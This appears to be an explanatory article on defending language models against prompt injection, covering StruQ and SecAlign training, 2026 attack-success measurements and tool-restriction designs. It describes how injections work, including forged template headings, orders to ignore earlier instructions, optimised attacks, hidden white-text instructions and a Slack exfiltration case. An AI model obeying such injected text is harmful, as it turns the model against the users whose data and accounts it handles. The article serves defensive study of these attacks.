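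It also isn't always clear which instructions the model should ignore. If a user asks an assistant to complete the tasks listed in an email, the instructions in that email are legitimate. In a database query, by contrast, a visitor's search term should always be treated as data.

### StruQ: a template that the data can't imitate

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, see prompt injection as another case of the old pattern and propose the old solution, an interface that accepts the instruction and the data separately. Their system, StruQ, separates the two in the prompt template and then trains the model to follow only the instruction.

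Before the prompt reaches the model, a program puts the instruction and the data into a fixed template. The headings that introduce the instruction, the data and the response consist of tokens reserved for that purpose. The program then deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one forbidden string can join the pieces on either side into another. The filtered data can't contain a genuine heading.

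The reserved tokens are new to the model, so they have no learned embeddings. Chen and colleagues start each one from the embedding of an ordinary word with the same meaning, such as "instruction", and let training change it. Fine-tuning was too short for the model to learn what the tokens meant without a sensible starting point.

The last step is to train the model to follow only instructions under the instruction heading. Chen and colleagues take a standard set of instructions, data and answers and leave half the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they add the instruction from another random example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer, under an imitation heading, before the added instruction. Examples without a data part stay unchanged. The correct answer is always the answer to the original instruction. Nobody has to write malicious examples by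 hand, because an ordinary instruction becomes an injection when it is placed in the data.

The tests used 208 texts and two models with 7 billion parameters. Each injection was an instruction to print a certain word. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the models printed it.

| Injection | Llama, no defence | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction added at the end of the data | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
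| The same, with an order to ignore earlier instructions | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Fake answer under the template's own headings | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Entries from a public injection contest | 52 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Text that another language model adapts to each input | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Text that a search adapts to each input, using the model's gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

Without StruQ, these small models usually did not follow a plain instruction in the data, but they nearly always followed one that copied the template's headings. The models have learned to rely on the headings, so an attacker who can forge them can exploit that reliance.

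StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less, with almost no loss in quality. GPT-4 rated Llama's answers better than those of a reference model 67.6% of the time with StruQ and 67.2% without it, while Mistral's figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with StruQ. Attacks that a program adapts to each input still succeeded far too often. The researchers suggest this is because these attacks fit the injected text to the task, whereas the training examples contained instructions chosen at random. The gradient-based search requires access to the model's weights, which most attackers of a commercial service lack.

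### SecAlign: showing the model the wrong answer too

*SecAlign*, which Sizhe Chen also led, changes only the training. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer to each attacked example but never shows the model the answer it should avoid. This would hardly matter in a classifier with two labels, because making one label more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model can write an enormous number of answers, so raising the probability of one may barely lower the probability of the answer the attacker wants.

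SecAlign therefore uses three parts for every training example: an input *x* with an injected instruction, the answer *y*_w to the real instruction, and the answer *y*_l to the injected one. Both answers already exist in the original dataset, because the injected instruction comes from another example. The training minimises a loss from preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to teach models which answers people prefer:

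*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_w | *x*) / π₀(*y*_w | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l | *x*) / π₀(*y*_l | *x*)])

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to answer *y*, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, limits how strongly training pushes the model away from its starting point.

At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the wrong answer by 30 and leaves that of the right answer unchanged. The number inside σ is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, σ(3) is 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. On Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the wrong answers to about −140 and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

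The next table shows how often the most successful attack worked on two chat models, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97 | 45 | 8 |

SecAlign did not lower the quality of either model's answers, while StruQ lowered Llama 3's score by about 4.5 points. SecAlign trained less than 0.5% of the weights, using LoRA, and its training included none of the optimised attacks. The attackers in the test had full access to the finished model.

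These are very good results for so small a change, but 8% of 208 texts is still about 17 successful injections, all of which a parameterised query would have stopped. The main tests also used one short injected command in single, self-contained tasks, a much simpler setting than an agent that reads dozens of web pages and then acts.

OpenAI trains its models to follow a more general version of the same idea, the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and both outrank text from tools. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) calls this ranking a key part of safe deployment. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an early model with this training, a simple hand-written injection worked 1% of the time. They could not run the optimised attacks because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's weights.

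### Measurements from 2026

Current models resist injection far better than the models of 2023 did, though attack success rates depend heavily on the test. The largest public evidence comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through the text that agents read. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several large developers helped build the contest, which has continued with new rounds, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

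Even a rate of 0.5% can matter, because an attacker can try more than once. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate would have been about 38% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. Against Claude Opus 5, attacks succeeded in only 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested with its own software.

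The setting can affect whether a prompt injection succeeds more than the model does. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

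Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Luna failed slightly less often than Sol, at 2.94% compared with 3.77%. It also warns that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

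Most of these figures come from companies testing their own products, and some publish very little. VentureBeat found four types of injection test in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8, one in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and none in Google's documents for Gemini 3. Defences have also generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found this in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports the same for newer training methods.

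Few specialists expect training alone to solve prompt injection. Schneier writes that preventing it is impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never go away entirely.

### Limiting what the application can do

Even if some injections will always succeed, a developer can limit the damage. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool available to the model, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model.

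OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing injections to the tricks people use on customer service staff. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT looked like a colleague's email about a company reorganisation and worked 50% of the time in testing. A filter would struggle to recognise such a message because it would have to detect a lie without knowing the facts. A company that lets its staff issue refunds expects customers to deceive them sometimes, so it caps how much each employee can pay out.

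OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, which lets an attacker influence the model, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. In the Slack attack, the source was the public channel and the sink was a link that could carry private text to an outside address. Removing either would have stopped the attack, even if the model always obeyed the injected instruction. To guard against this kind of sink, before ChatGPT sends information from a conversation to an outside address, the software either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer.

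Google uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses its Gemini agent can open or send information to. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that it does this because no detector catches every injection. The agent also asks for confirmation before actions with serious consequences. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI recommends giving its own browser agent narrow instructions and offers a mode in which the agent isn't logged in to the user's accounts.

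David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has opened an email from a stranger should be able to do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the user's files or send messages in the user's name.

The rule is strict enough to work against injections nobody has foreseen, but it also removes much of what makes an agent useful. People want an assistant that can read a stranger's invoice and pay it. Asking the user to approve each payment restores that ability, but the protection then depends on the user reading each request carefully. The more often the assistant asks, the less likely that becomes.

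Limits on a model's actions also can't protect its answer. The shop's classifier has no tools and can produce only two words, but the customer with the leaking kettle can still try to make it produce the one they want. Similarly, an applicant can try to change their score from a hiring tool by hiding an instruction in white text on a white page. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
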